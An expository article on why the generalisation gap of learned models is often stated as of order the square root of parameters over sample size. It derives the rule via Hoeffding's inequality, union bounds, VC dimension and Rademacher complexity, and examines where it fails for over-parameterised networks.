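# The generalisation gap and the square root of parameters over sample size

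## What is the generalisation gap, and what is claimed about it?

The generalisation gap of a machine-learning model is its expected loss on new data minus its average loss on its training data. The gap is usually positive because models usually do better on their training examples than on new ones. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when learning from examples works, has a well-known rule that a model with p parameters and n training examples should have a gap of order √(p/n). Under this rule, the gap grows with the square root of the number of parameters and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. People use the formula to make at least three different claims, and whether the rule is true depends on which claim is meant.

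### Learning from a sample

For a program that sorts photographs, each input x is a photograph and each output y is the name of the object in it. The usual set-up, which Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin lay out in *Deep learning* (2021), assumes only that the n training pairs (x, y) are independent draws from one unknown probability distribution, and that new cases are drawn from the same distribution. Two identical photographs may carry different labels, in which case no program can be right every time.

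A loss function assigns a number to each prediction to measure how wrong it is. In classification, the simplest loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate, which cannot exceed 1.

A model such as a neural network has p adjustable numbers, its parameters, and each setting of them gives a function from photographs to labels. The hypothesis class is the set of all functions that the model can represent as its parameters vary. Training is a search through this class for a function f with a low training loss, which is the average

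training loss of f = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)],

where ℓ is the loss function. Users of the model care about something else, the test loss: the expected value of ℓ(f(x), y) on a new pair from the distribution. Nobody can compute it exactly without knowing the distribution, but a set of examples kept out of training gives an estimate.

If someone fixes f before looking at any data, its average loss on n examples is an ordinary sample average, which quickly settles near the test loss as n grows. The chapter *Generalization in Classification* in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* calculates that roughly 15,000 examples give 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 0.01 above the measured one. None of this depends on the number of parameters.

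The argument fails after training, because the same examples are used both to choose the function and to measure its error. The textbook's extreme case is a memoriser, which stores every training photograph with its label and guesses at random on anything else. With ten equally common labels, it has a training error of 0, a test error of 0.9 and therefore a gap of 0.9.

Hardt and Recht (2021) point out in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* that even a small generalisation gap concerns only new data from the training distribution, and that large models which generalise well in this sense can fail dramatically after small changes in their environment.

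### Gap, test error and excess risk

Rearranging the definition gives

test loss = training loss + generalisation gap,

an identity that Hardt and Recht call tautological yet important. If optimisation makes the training loss small, only the gap is left to worry about. The identity also makes clear that the gap alone is no measure of quality. A program that answers "dog" to every photograph has a gap close to zero and is useless.

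The excess risk is different again. It is the model's test loss minus the lowest test loss of any function in its class, so it measures the price of learning from a finite sample instead of the whole distribution. Suppose that two models learn from the same data, one with a small hypothesis class and one with a large class (the figures are invented):

| | Training error | Test error | Gap | Best test error in the class | Excess risk |
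|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small class | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Large class | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The large model's gap is almost five times as wide as the small model's, but its error rate on new photographs is less than half as high. Its class contains much better functions, and training found a fairly good one. Choosing the model with the smaller gap would therefore mean choosing the worse model.

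Excess risk rose with the gap in this example, and there is reason to expect the two to be linked. Bartlett and colleagues' decomposition of excess risk shows that, for a model with the lowest training loss in its class, the excess risk is at most the gap plus the sampling error of one fixed function, the best in the class. A bound on the gap is therefore very nearly a bound on the excess risk.

Writers use the terms inconsistently, which causes confusion. Hardt and Recht note that the gap is also called "generalization error" or "excess risk", while other writers use generalisation error to mean the test loss. Bartlett and colleagues measure excess risk against the best of all possible functions, whether or not it is in the class, and call the shortfall against the best function in the class the estimation error.

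Real networks can also have both a wide gap and a low test error. Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026), in *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, trained image classifiers of many sizes on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories with 50,000 training examples. The test error of their plain convolutional network fell from 58.3% at about 22,000 parameters to 24.7% at 4.7 million. This largest version was the best plain network in the experiment, and it had almost fitted its training data. Its average training loss, which is higher when a network is less confident in the right answer, was 0.028. Each misclassified picture has a loss of at least 0.69, so the network misclassified at most about 4% of the training pictures. The gap between its training and test error rates was therefore between 20 and 25 percentage points.

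### One formula, three claims

Hardt and Recht observe that bounds on the gap routinely take the form √(complexity/n), with different authors measuring complexity in different ways. The square root reflects the size of random fluctuations in an average of n draws. Using the number of parameters, p, as the measure of complexity gives √(p/n).

The formula can be read as an upper bound, meaning that with high probability over the draw of the training data, no function in the hypothesis class has a gap larger than some constant times √(p/n). A guarantee that covers every function in a class at once is called uniform convergence. It holds for any distribution and any training method, but the actual gap may be far smaller than the bound.

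The classical theorem uses, in place of p, the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers, it is essentially the number of parameters. For neural networks, Bartlett and colleagues report that it grows at least in proportion to p and, for common designs, can reach about p times the number of layers. For deep networks, √(p/n) is therefore a somewhat optimistic version of the theorem's bound.

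The formula can also be an attained rate, meaning that for some learners and some data, the loss on new cases is worse by an amount of order √(p/n), so nobody could prove a better bound without further assumptions. Bartlett and colleagues report a classical result that for every method that picks a function from a class of VC dimension d, some distribution makes the excess risk at least a constant times √(d/n). This result concerns excess risk under the worst distribution for each method, and it takes a separate argument to show whether the gap itself gets that large.

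Lastly, the formula can describe trained networks. The claim is then an empirical one, that the gap measured across many network and dataset sizes grows like √p and shrinks like 1/√n. Worst-case theorems cannot establish this, because an upper bound of 0.5 allows a gap of 0.001 as well as one of 0.4, and a distribution built to make a learner fail need not resemble photographs or text.

Evidence that the square-root rule describes trained networks has to come from experiments. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) fit the losses of trained networks with a formula that includes an overfitting term, c·p^a/n^b, where n counts distinct training examples. The square-root rule would require a and b to equal one half, but Bryant and Liu estimate both from the data. They fit the lowest loss on held-out data during training, not the gap, so their exponents bear on the rule only indirectly.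 *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that larger models overfit faster when training repeats the same data, which supports the weaker point that model size matters.

### The trouble with more parameters than examples

A model is over-parameterised when it has more parameters than training examples (p > n), which makes √(p/n) greater than 1. With one million parameters and 50,000 examples, √(p/n) is √20, or about 4.5, but an error rate cannot exceed 1.

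As an upper bound, the claim is still true, since every error rate is below 4.5, but it is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 1 anyway. If the claim is instead that the gap in error rate actually grows as the formula describes, the formula must stop holding before p reaches n/C², where C is the constant in front of the square root, because no learner can have a gap above 1. As a description of over-parameterised networks, the formula cannot be literally true.

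In practice, the bound stops being useful well before p reaches n. A common version, given by Hardt and Recht, has an extra factor of ln n under the root. For a linear classifier with 50,000 examples, that version exceeds 1 at about 4,600 parameters. Sharper proofs remove the logarithm, but even then, when p is a quarter of n, the bound for a two-way classifier is 0.5, which guarantees nothing better than tossing a coin.

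"Of order" allows for a constant factor, but no single constant would fit all the results that Hardt and Recht give for a network with 1,649,402 parameters on CIFAR-10, a ten-category relative of CIFAR-100 with the same number of training pictures. The network labelled every training picture correctly and scored between 85.75% and 89.31% on the test pictures, so the gap was between 0.11 and 0.14. Since √(p/n) is 5.7, the constant would have to vary between 1/54 and 1/40, even though p and n were the same in every run. The gap depended mostly on whether training used randomly cropped copies of the pictures, which the formula does not take into account.

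The constant would also have to change with the design of the network. In the experiment by Alnemari and colleagues, the constant would have to be between 1/48 and 1/39 for the largest plain network. Their largest MobileNetV2, a design meant for phones, had 19.8 million parameters and a test error of 29.85%. Its gap cannot exceed its test error, so its constant is at most 1/66. A fixed constant would only delay the problem to larger networks, since any multiple of √(p/n) exceeds 1 when p is large enough.

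For language models, it is also not obvious what counts as an example. The usual recipe for training with a fixed amount of computation gives a model about one parameter for every 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, according to Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. If each token counts as an example, √(p/n) is about 0.22. But the classical set-up needs independent examples, and the tokens in a document are not independent, so the examples ought to be whole documents. Modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, which puts √(p/n) above 10. Yet the observed gap is extremely small when training makes only a few passes through the text.

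None of this refutes the mathematics. Bartlett and colleagues conclude that requiring the sample to grow with the number of parameters is "at odds with empirical experience", and they suspect that training does not use everything a network could represent. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, goes further and argues that older theory already solves the problem. On this view, a huge hypothesis class does no harm if the learner prefers simple functions within it, and a useful bound should depend on how much the trained model can be compressed.

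### What hangs on the dependence

The most direct use of the rule is to decide how much data to collect. Setting √(p/n) equal to a tolerable gap g and solving gives n = p/g². A gap of 0.05 then requires 400 examples per parameter, or 400 million examples for a model with a million parameters. Halving the gap takes four times as much data, while doubling the parameters takes twice as much. If the gap followed p/n instead, halving it would take only twice as much data, so the exponent can make a large difference to the cost of labelling.

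The rule greatly overestimates how much data existing networks need. It would have required more than 130 million pictures for the CIFAR-10 network with the gap of 0.11, but 50,000 were enough. According to Dive into Deep Learning, guarantees of this type may require trillions of examples on tasks where thousands suffice.

The rule also bears on how far anyone can trust results on the training data. If the gap is reliably small, a low training loss is good evidence that a model will do well on new cases. An engineer with one finished model can find this out more easily by testing it on held-out examples, according to the Princeton course notes *Basics of generalization theory*. According to the notes, the theory is valuable earlier in the process, for understanding which architectures, training algorithms and datasets lead to small gaps.

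As models grow, how the gap changes with size matters more than its value at any one size. Finzi and colleagues point out that larger language models reach lower training losses, so the gap must shrink at least as fast or it will eventually dominate the test loss. Developers usually increase p and n in proportion, so √(p/n) stays constant and a gap proportional to it would not shrink.

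## Why does a square root appear when parameters are counted?

The square root in √(p/n) comes from how an average fluctuates, and the p comes from counting the functions that a model with p parameters can represent. Two standard probability results, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, are enough to derive the formula for a model that runs at finite precision. This gives the first of the three claims, an upper bound on the generalisation gap of every function in a hypothesis class.

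### One function, fixed in advance

Suppose someone picks a classifier before seeing any data. Its training error is the average of n independent zeros and ones, one for each training example. The variance of such an average is 1/n times the variance of a single term, so its standard deviation shrinks like 1/√n. A classifier with a test error of 0.3 will typically have a training error within about 0.005 of that on 10,000 examples. Making this gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many examples.

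Hoeffding's inequality turns this into a guarantee. For losses between 0 and 1, in the one-sided form that Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, use,

probability that the gap exceeds ε ≤ exp(−2nε²).

Let δ be the right-hand side, which is the chance that the guarantee fails. Solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

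With δ = 0.05 and a margin of 0.01, this gives about 15,000 examples, the figure in Dive into Deep Learning. The margin grows slowly as δ shrinks, because it depends on δ only through its logarithm. With the same number of examples, going from a failure rate of one in twenty to one in a million slightly more than doubles the margin. The rest of the derivation depends on this slow growth.

### Why the guarantee fails after training

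Hoeffding's inequality does not cover a function that training picked using the same data on which its error is measured. As Bousquet and colleagues explain, each function has a small set of unlucky samples, on which its training error is much lower than its true error. These sets differ between functions, so almost any sample is unlucky for some function in a large class. Minimising training error tends to select those functions.

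Suppose the labels of 100 training examples are coin tosses, so that every classifier has a test error of 0.5. A single classifier fixed in advance has a 0.18% chance of getting 35 or fewer of them wrong. But if 1,000 classifiers guess independently and we keep the one with the lowest training error, the chance that it gets 35 or fewer wrong is about 83%. In that case its gap is at least 0.15, because its test error is still 0.5.

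The remedy is a guarantee that holds for all the candidates at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For a class of N functions, the probability that any of them has a gap above ε is therefore at most N·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap of every function in the class ≤ √((ln N + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

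This holds for whichever function training picks, regardless of the training method. For the 1,000 guessing classifiers and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.22, and the largest gap among them is typically about 0.16. The bound is fairly close here because the classifiers are independent.

The argument is useful because the margin depends only on the logarithm of N, which is possible because exp(−2nε²) falls so quickly. Chebyshev's inequality, which is cruder and uses only the variance, limits the failure probability of one function to 1/(4nε²). The same union bound would then give a margin of √(N/(4nδ)), which grows with the square root of the number of functions. Since N is exponential in the number of parameters, this bound would be useless even for tiny models.

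The bound also holds for every distribution of the data, even if some kinds of example are so rare that the training set contains none of them. A model may get these examples wrong, but they will hardly ever occur in future data either, so the mistakes add almost nothing to the test error. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) gives the example of a coffee drinker who never buys coffee for less than one euro. A model trained on the drinker's data has no basis for predictions about cheaper coffee, but the drinker will hardly ever buy it.

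The loss does have to have a limited range, and Petersen and Zech's version multiplies the bound by the width of that range. The error rate meets this condition, but cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, can be arbitrarily large on a single confident mistake.

### From functions to parameters

A computer stores each parameter with a fixed number of bits, b. Each bit has two possible values, so a model with p parameters has at most 2^(pb) different settings and can represent at most that many functions. Hence ln N is at most pb·ln 2, and

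gap ≤ √((pb·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)) ≈ √(b·ln 2/2) × √(p/n).

This is the square-root rule, with a constant that depends only on the precision of the parameters. The constant is about 1.7 for 8 bits, 2.4 for 16 bits and 3.3 for 32 bits. The square root appears because the number of functions grows exponentially in p, while the probability that any given function has a gap larger than ε falls exponentially in nε². The two balance when nε² is proportional to p, so ε is proportional to √(p/n).

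For a model with 1,000 parameters of 16 bits and a million training examples, the bound is about 0.07. If the model has a training error of 0.10, its test error is almost certainly below 0.18. The δ term hardly matters, because lowering the failure probability from one in twenty to one in a billion changes the bound only in the fourth decimal place.

For 25 million parameters of 16 bits each and 1.28 million examples, the bound is about 10, which is vacuous. These are roughly the sizes of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and ImageNet, the image collection researchers usually train it on. Petersen and Zech compare several well-known ImageNet models, and all of them have more parameters than training images. The largest has about 1,000 times as many parameters as images, which puts the 16-bit bound above 70.

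Lowering the precision of the parameters reduces the bound, but not to below 1. *Basics of generalization theory* suggests replacing the parameters of a trained network with 8-bit integers. If the rounded network still performs well on the training set, the union bound applies to it. For the ResNet-50 figures, the bound is 7.4 with 8 bits per parameter and 2.6 with a single bit. It would fall below 1 only if the whole network could be described in about 3.7 million bits, or 0.15 bits per parameter. That is more plausible than it sounds, because ln N is essentially the number of bits needed to single out one function, and some trained networks have descriptions much shorter than their raw parameters.

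The bound is this loose partly because its derivation gives up precision in several places, which Bousquet and colleagues list. Hoeffding's inequality ignores the variance of the loss, which is small for a function that is nearly always right. The union bound adds up the failure probabilities as if the functions were unrelated, although two networks differing in one bit of one parameter usually make almost identical predictions. And the guarantee has to cover the worst function in the class, which training may never choose.

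### Parameters that are real numbers

Mathematicians usually treat parameters as real numbers. The class is then infinite, and so is ln N. One way round this is to lay a fine grid over the parameter values and apply the union bound to the grid points alone. Every other setting lies close to a grid point and has nearly the same loss. For a network with L hidden layers, at most w units in any layer and weights between −B and B, Petersen and Zech's version of this argument replaces pb·ln 2 by approximately

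p·ln(p√n) + L·p·ln(2Bw),

for common activation functions. Both terms are proportional to p. The factor that multiplies p is the logarithm of the number of grid values per parameter, so it does the same job as the number of bits. Depth comes in because a small change to an early weight can grow at every later layer, and deeper networks therefore need a finer grid. With about 1,000 parameters, three hidden layers, at most 20 units per layer, weights between −1 and 1 and a million examples, the grid needs the equivalent of 36 bits per parameter.

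The grid argument works only if the weights have a known limit. An older approach, due to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, needs no such limit because it counts labellings instead of functions. The growth function Π(n) is the largest number of different ways a class of two-way classifiers can label n points. It is at most 2ⁿ, however many functions the class contains.

An interval classifier labels a number 1 if it lies between a and b, and 0 otherwise. There are infinitely many choices of a and b, but moving an endpoint changes the labels only when it passes a data point. On 100 points, these classifiers produce only 5,051 of the more than 10³⁰ possible labellings. Their VC dimension is 2 because they can label two points in all four ways, but can never label the outer two of three points 1 and the middle one 0.

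The Sauer–Shelah lemma generalises the example. If a class has VC dimension d, then for n ≥ d,

Π(n) ≤ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) ≤ (en/d)^d,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of n. The intervals attain the first bound exactly. The lemma follows from a neat combinatorial fact: any collection of labellings shatters at least as many subsets of the points as it has members, where shattering a subset means labelling it in every possible way. A class of VC dimension d shatters no subset with more than d points, and the sum counts all the smaller ones. Up to n = d the number of labellings can double with each new point, but beyond that it grows only like a polynomial in n.

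Π(n) cannot yet replace N, because two functions may agree on all the training points and still have different test errors. The standard solution, given by Bousquet and colleagues, is a "ghost sample", a second set of n examples that exists only in the proof. If a function's test error is far above its training error, its error on the ghost sample will probably be far above its training error too. The probability that some function's test error exceeds its training error by at least ε is at most twice the probability that some function's ghost error exceeds its training error by at least ε/2, provided that nε² is at least 2.

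The comparison now involves only 2n points, on which the class has at most Π(2n) labellings. Fix these points, arrange them in pairs, and toss a coin for each pair to decide which member belongs to the training sample. For a single labelling, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading split, and the union bound then covers all the labellings. With the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

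gap of every function in the class ≤ 2√(2(d·ln(2en/d) + ln(2/δ))/n).

For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a million examples, this comes to 0.26. Petersen and Zech quote a version with better constants that gives 0.13. Counting 16-bit parameters gave 0.07 for a model of the same size, so the cruder count can give a tighter bound for small models.

### The logarithm and how to remove it

The VC bound is of order √(d·ln(n/d)/n), which is slightly worse than √(d/n). The logarithm appears because the number of labellings grows roughly like n^d, and the union bound treats every labelling as a separate risk, even though many are nearly the same. If two functions disagree on one training point out of a million, their training errors differ by at most a millionth, and a sample that is misleading for one is almost as misleading for the other.

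A technique called chaining takes advantage of these similarities. It approximates each function by a coarse representative, then by a closer one, and so on, so that at step k the representative disagrees with the function on at most a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the points. Two facts make this work:

- A theorem by David Haussler limits the number of representatives needed at step k to about (4e·2ᵏ)^d, whatever the value of n. The logarithm of this number is roughly d times k plus a constant.
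- The correction from one step to the next changes the labels of only about a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the points, so its random fluctuation is only about √(2⁻ᵏ/n).

Applying the union bound to the corrections at step k gives a term of order √(2⁻ᵏ·k·d/n). The finer steps involve many more representatives, but the corrections shrink much faster than the logarithm of the number of representatives grows. The terms for all k sum to a constant times √(d/n), so the bound no longer contains ln n. Bousquet and colleagues state the result for the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its functions can fit random labels and bounds the gap up to a constant factor.

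The improvement matters more for theory than for practice. With a thousand examples per unit of VC dimension, √ln(n/d) is only 2.6, and the unspecified constant in the chaining bound can easily be larger.

### VC dimension and the number of parameters

The bound now contains d instead of p, but the two are equal for linear classifiers. A linear classifier with k inputs has k weights and a threshold, so p = k + 1. *Deep learning theory lecture notes* (Telgarsky, 2021) proves that its VC dimension is also k + 1. The classifier can give any labels to the origin and the k points at distance 1 along the axes, because the threshold sets the label of the origin and each weight then sets the label of one axis point. It cannot do this for any set of k + 2 points. By Radon's lemma, any such set can be divided into two groups whose convex hulls overlap, and no flat boundary can separate those groups.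 In the plane, for example, four points either form a quadrilateral with crossing diagonals or have one point inside the triangle of the others (or on its edge).

In neural networks the relation depends on the activation function, the rule that each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, settled the case of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. Their paper and a set of lecture slides, UBC's *Is ERM enough?* (2023), give the following orders of magnitude for networks with p parameters, L layers and U units:

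| Activation function | Largest VC dimension |
|---|---|
| Threshold (output 0 or 1) | p·ln p |
| ReLU and other piecewise-linear functions | between pL·ln(p/L) and pL·ln p |
| Sigmoid (a smooth step from 0 to 1) | between p² and p²U² |

Counting patterns of activity explains the difference between the first two rows. In a threshold network, once the outputs of one layer are known on all n points, the next layer's inputs are fixed zeros and ones, so only its own parameters can change its outputs. Telgarsky shows that the whole network then has at most (n + 1)^p patterns of activity. Shattering n points requires 2ⁿ patterns, which is impossible once n exceeds 6p·ln p (for p ≥ 12).

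A ReLU unit passes on the size of its input, so later layers still respond to changes in every earlier weight. Each layer can multiply the number of patterns by a factor with p in the exponent, so L layers can bring the exponent to pL. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues account for the position of the parameters by replacing L in the upper bound with an effective depth, which is close to 1 if most parameters are near the output and of order L if they are near the input or spread evenly.

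The lower bound uses a network that stores labels in the binary digits of its parameters. The first layer selects one stored number, and the remaining layers extract the digit that the input specifies. A single parameter can therefore hold the labels of about L·ln(p/L) points.

For ResNet-50, with 25 million parameters and 50 layers, the UBC slides put the VC dimension above one billion. Telgarsky warns that the lower bounds hold for one specially designed architecture of each size, so they do not show that ResNet-50 reaches such a number. Finite precision also limits the VC dimension, because a network with p parameters of b bits each can represent at most 2^(pb) functions, and a class of that size cannot shatter more than pb points. With 16-bit parameters, the VC dimension of ResNet-50 is therefore at most 400 million, a bound that does not depend on depth. The extra factor of depth can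 thus overstate the capacity of a network on a real computer.

The capacity of transformers, the networks behind most language models, might also grow with the length of the input. Transformers use attention, which lets each position in a text draw on information from other positions. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, study "hard" attention, in which each position draws only on the positions with the highest score. For inputs of T tokens, they find a VC dimension of at most order pL·ln(pT), with a nearly matching lower bound. Length enters this bound only through the logarithm, so for a model with a billion parameters, going from a thousand tokens to a million raises it by about a quarter.

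Language models in practice use softmax attention, which takes a weighted average over all positions. Yang and colleagues avoid it because it can imitate sigmoid units, whose bounds are much larger. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a softmax transformer of fixed size, the VC dimension grows no faster than T⁴, so the bound on the gap grows like T²/√n. The paper also constructs transformers whose VC dimension grows in proportion to T, so the true growth rate may lie anywhere between T and T⁴.

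### One parameter, unlimited capacity

Parameter count can fail completely as a measure of capacity. The classifier that labels a number x by the sign of sin(tx) has a single parameter, t, but an infinite VC dimension. Bousquet et al. and Petersen and Zech both cite this example.

The proof uses binary digits again. For the points 2, 4, 8, …, 2ᵐ, we write the desired labels as a string of digits, with 0 for plus and 1 for minus. We put the string after a binary point, add a final 1, and let t be π times the resulting number. Multiplying by 2ⁱ moves the i-th digit to just before the binary point, where it determines the sign of the sine. For the labels plus, minus, minus, plus, the binary number is 0.01101, or 0.40625 in decimal. At x = 2, 4, 8 and 16, the classifier then computes the sines of 0.8125π, 1.625π, 3.25π and 6.5π, whose signs match the labels. The same method works for any m.

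For this class, √(p/n) is about 0.001 with a million examples, but the gap is not guaranteed to be that small. Petersen and Zech note that when the VC dimension is infinite, no learning algorithm reliably gets close to the best function in the class for every distribution.

The trick needs unlimited precision, however. If a computer stores t in 64 bits, the class has at most 2⁶⁴ functions, and the union bound limits the gap to about 0.005 with a million examples and δ = 0.05. The bound for finite classes depends on the number of distinct functions, and the parameter count p is a good stand-in for the logarithm of that number only when each parameter contributes a moderate number of bits.

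Parameter count can also greatly overstate a model's capacity. If an engineer replaces every weight of a linear classifier with the sum of 1,000 separate parameters, p grows a thousandfold and √(p/n) grows by a factor of about 32. With real-valued parameters, the classifier can still represent exactly the same functions, so its VC dimension does not change.

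## How does Rademacher complexity give the same rate?

Rademacher complexity measures how well the best function in a class can match random noise on the training inputs, regardless of the number of parameters. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the intuition that if a class cannot fit noise well, its performance on the training data is a reliable guide to its performance on new data. For models that are linear in their parameters, Rademacher complexity also gives the rate √(p/n), where p is now the dimension of a space.

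### Fitting coin tosses

Take n training inputs and toss a coin for each, so that input xᵢ gets a random sign σᵢ, either +1 or −1. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class F on these inputs is

R̂(F) = average over all sign patterns of the maximum over f in F of (1/n) × [σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ)].

If f is a classifier with outputs +1 and −1, the quantity inside the maximum is the correlation between its outputs and the coin-toss labels. It is 1 if f matches every label and 0 if f matches half of them. A correlation of c corresponds to an error rate of (1 − c)/2 on these labels.

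Four points on a line have only 16 possible sign patterns, so the complexity can be worked out by hand. The smallest interesting class contains two classifiers, one that always answers +1 and one that always answers −1. In the 2 patterns where all four signs agree, one of the classifiers has a correlation of 1. In the 8 patterns where one sign differs from the other three, the better classifier has a correlation of 0.5. In the 6 evenly split patterns, both have a correlation of 0. The complexity is the average of the best correlations over all 16 patterns, (2 × 1 + 8 × 0.5)/16 = 0.375.

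A threshold classifier answers −1 to the left of some cut-off and +1 to the right of it. Depending on the cut-off, it can label the four points in five ways, and it does better against the coin tosses:

| Class | Patterns with best correlation 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two constant classifiers | 2 | 8 | 6 | 0.375 |
| Threshold classifiers | 5 | 9 | 2 | 0.594 |
| All 16 labellings | 16 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

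A class with only one function has a complexity of 0, because its correlation with random signs averages out.

Rademacher complexity depends only on the values of the functions on the sample, so redundant parameters, such as the 1,000 that replaced each weight of a linear classifier, do not affect it. The one-parameter classifier based on sin(tx), however, has a complexity of 1 on the points 2, 4, 8 and 16, because it can label them in every possible way.

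Averaging functions does not raise the complexity either. Suppose a model outputs a weighted average of 1,000 threshold classifiers, with positive weights that add up to 1. The average's correlation with any sign pattern cannot exceed that of its best member, so the model has the same complexity as a single threshold classifier, even though it has about 2,000 parameters.

Definitions differ. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, multiply by 2/n instead of 1/n and take the absolute value of the sum. Telgarsky notes that most texts now omit the absolute value, partly because including it gives a class with a single function a positive complexity. With the absolute value, one constant classifier on the four points above would have complexity 0.375, the same as the pair.

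### From random signs to the gap

To bound the gap, we apply the definition to losses instead of predictions. Let ℓ∘F be the class of losses, with one member for each function f in F, and let R(ℓ∘F) be its Rademacher complexity averaged over training samples. Let the worst gap be the largest gap of any function in F on a given sample. We can prove by symmetrisation that the worst gap's average over training samples is at most 2R(ℓ∘F).

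The argument begins with a ghost sample, as in the VC proof. A function's test loss is its average loss over all possible ghost samples. Someone who picks the function after seeing the ghost sample can make the difference between ghost loss and training loss at least as large as someone who has to pick it beforehand. Hence

average worst gap ≤ average of the maximum over f of [ghost loss of f − training loss of f].

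Now we pair the first training example with the first ghost example, the second with the second, and so on. The difference in brackets is the average of n terms ℓ′ᵢ − ℓᵢ, where ℓ′ᵢ is the loss on the i-th ghost example and ℓᵢ the loss on the i-th training example. All 2n examples are independent draws from the same distribution, so swapping the two members of a pair has no effect on the right-hand side. But a swap reverses the sign of that pair's term. We can therefore multiply every term by a coin-toss sign, and the right-hand side becomes

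average of the maximum over f of (1/n) × [σ₁(ℓ′₁ − ℓ₁) + … + σₙ(ℓ′ₙ − ℓₙ)].

The last step splits the ghost losses from the training losses and maximises each sum on its own, which cannot decrease the total. Each maximum has an average of R(ℓ∘F), because −σᵢ has the same distribution as σᵢ. The two averages add up to 2R(ℓ∘F).

Unlike the VC proof, this argument does not need to count labellings, since the average over the signs is itself the measure of complexity.

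*Basics of generalization theory* explains the comparison of two samples in terms of flipped labels. If a binary classifier is wrong about an example, flipping the label makes the classifier right. A classifier that does well on the training sample and badly on the ghost sample is therefore one that does well on all 2n examples after the ghost labels are flipped. The gap can be large only if the class can fit data with half the labels flipped.

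The factor of 2 can make the bound looser than necessary. For the 1,000 guessing classifiers, the complexity of the losses and the typical largest gap are both about 0.16, but the bound is 0.32.

So far the argument bounds only the average of the worst gap, and an unlucky sample could have a much larger one. McDiarmid's inequality limits how likely this is. It extends Hoeffding's inequality from averages to any quantity that depends on n independent examples, as long as replacing one example changes the quantity by at most a fixed amount c. With probability at least 1 − δ, such a quantity exceeds its average by at most c√(n·ln(1/δ)/2).

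For losses between 0 and 1, replacing one training example changes the training loss of each function by at most 1/n. The largest of the gaps therefore also changes by at most 1/n. Setting c = 1/n gives the standard bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

gap of every function in the class ≤ 2R(ℓ∘F) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The second term equals Hoeffding's margin for a single function fixed in advance. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it is 0.012 for any class. Choosing a function from a large class increases only the first term.

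R(ℓ∘F) depends on the unknown distribution, but R̂(ℓ∘F), the complexity on the actual sample, does not. McDiarmid's inequality also limits the difference between the two, and Telgarsky combines the results into a bound of 2R̂(ℓ∘F) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). The second term is now 0.041 for the same 10,000 examples, but anyone with the training data can calculate the bound, at least in principle.

Rademacher complexity is difficult to calculate in practice. Bartlett and Mendelson prove that a single set of coin tosses gives a good estimate when n is large, but computing that estimate requires finding the function in the class that best fits the tosses, which they describe as hard for interesting classes. A search that misses the best function gives too low an estimate, and the resulting "bound" may then be smaller than the real gap.

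Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, wrote out the whole argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They had to address a problem that textbooks usually skip, which is that a maximum over uncountably many functions need not have a well-defined probability distribution. This problem does not arise if the functions vary continuously with their parameters, as the outputs of networks with ReLU or sigmoid units do, because a countable set of parameter settings then comes close enough to all the others.

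### From losses to predictions

It is usually easier to work out the complexity of a model's predictions than that of its losses. The contraction lemma, which Bartlett and Mendelson credit to Ledoux and Talagrand, relates the two, and *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) calls it the standard device for this purpose. If changing a prediction never changes the loss by more than L times as much, then on every sample

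R̂(ℓ∘F) ≤ L × R̂(F).

The proof replaces losses by predictions one example at a time. Averaging over the first sign alone involves two functions, f chosen for when the sign is plus and g for when it is minus. The first example then contributes half the difference between the loss of f and the loss of g, which is at most L/2 times the distance between their predictions. The remaining terms are symmetric in f and g, so we can call the function with the larger prediction f. The resulting bound is the original average with L·f(x₁) in place of the first loss. Repeating this for the other n − 1 examples proves the lemma.

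For a classifier with outputs +1 and −1, the error on an example is (1 − y·f(x))/2, so L is 1/2. This cancels the factor of 2 from symmetrisation:

gap of every classifier in the class ≤ R(F) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The labels have disappeared from the first term, which depends only on how the classifiers behave on the inputs.

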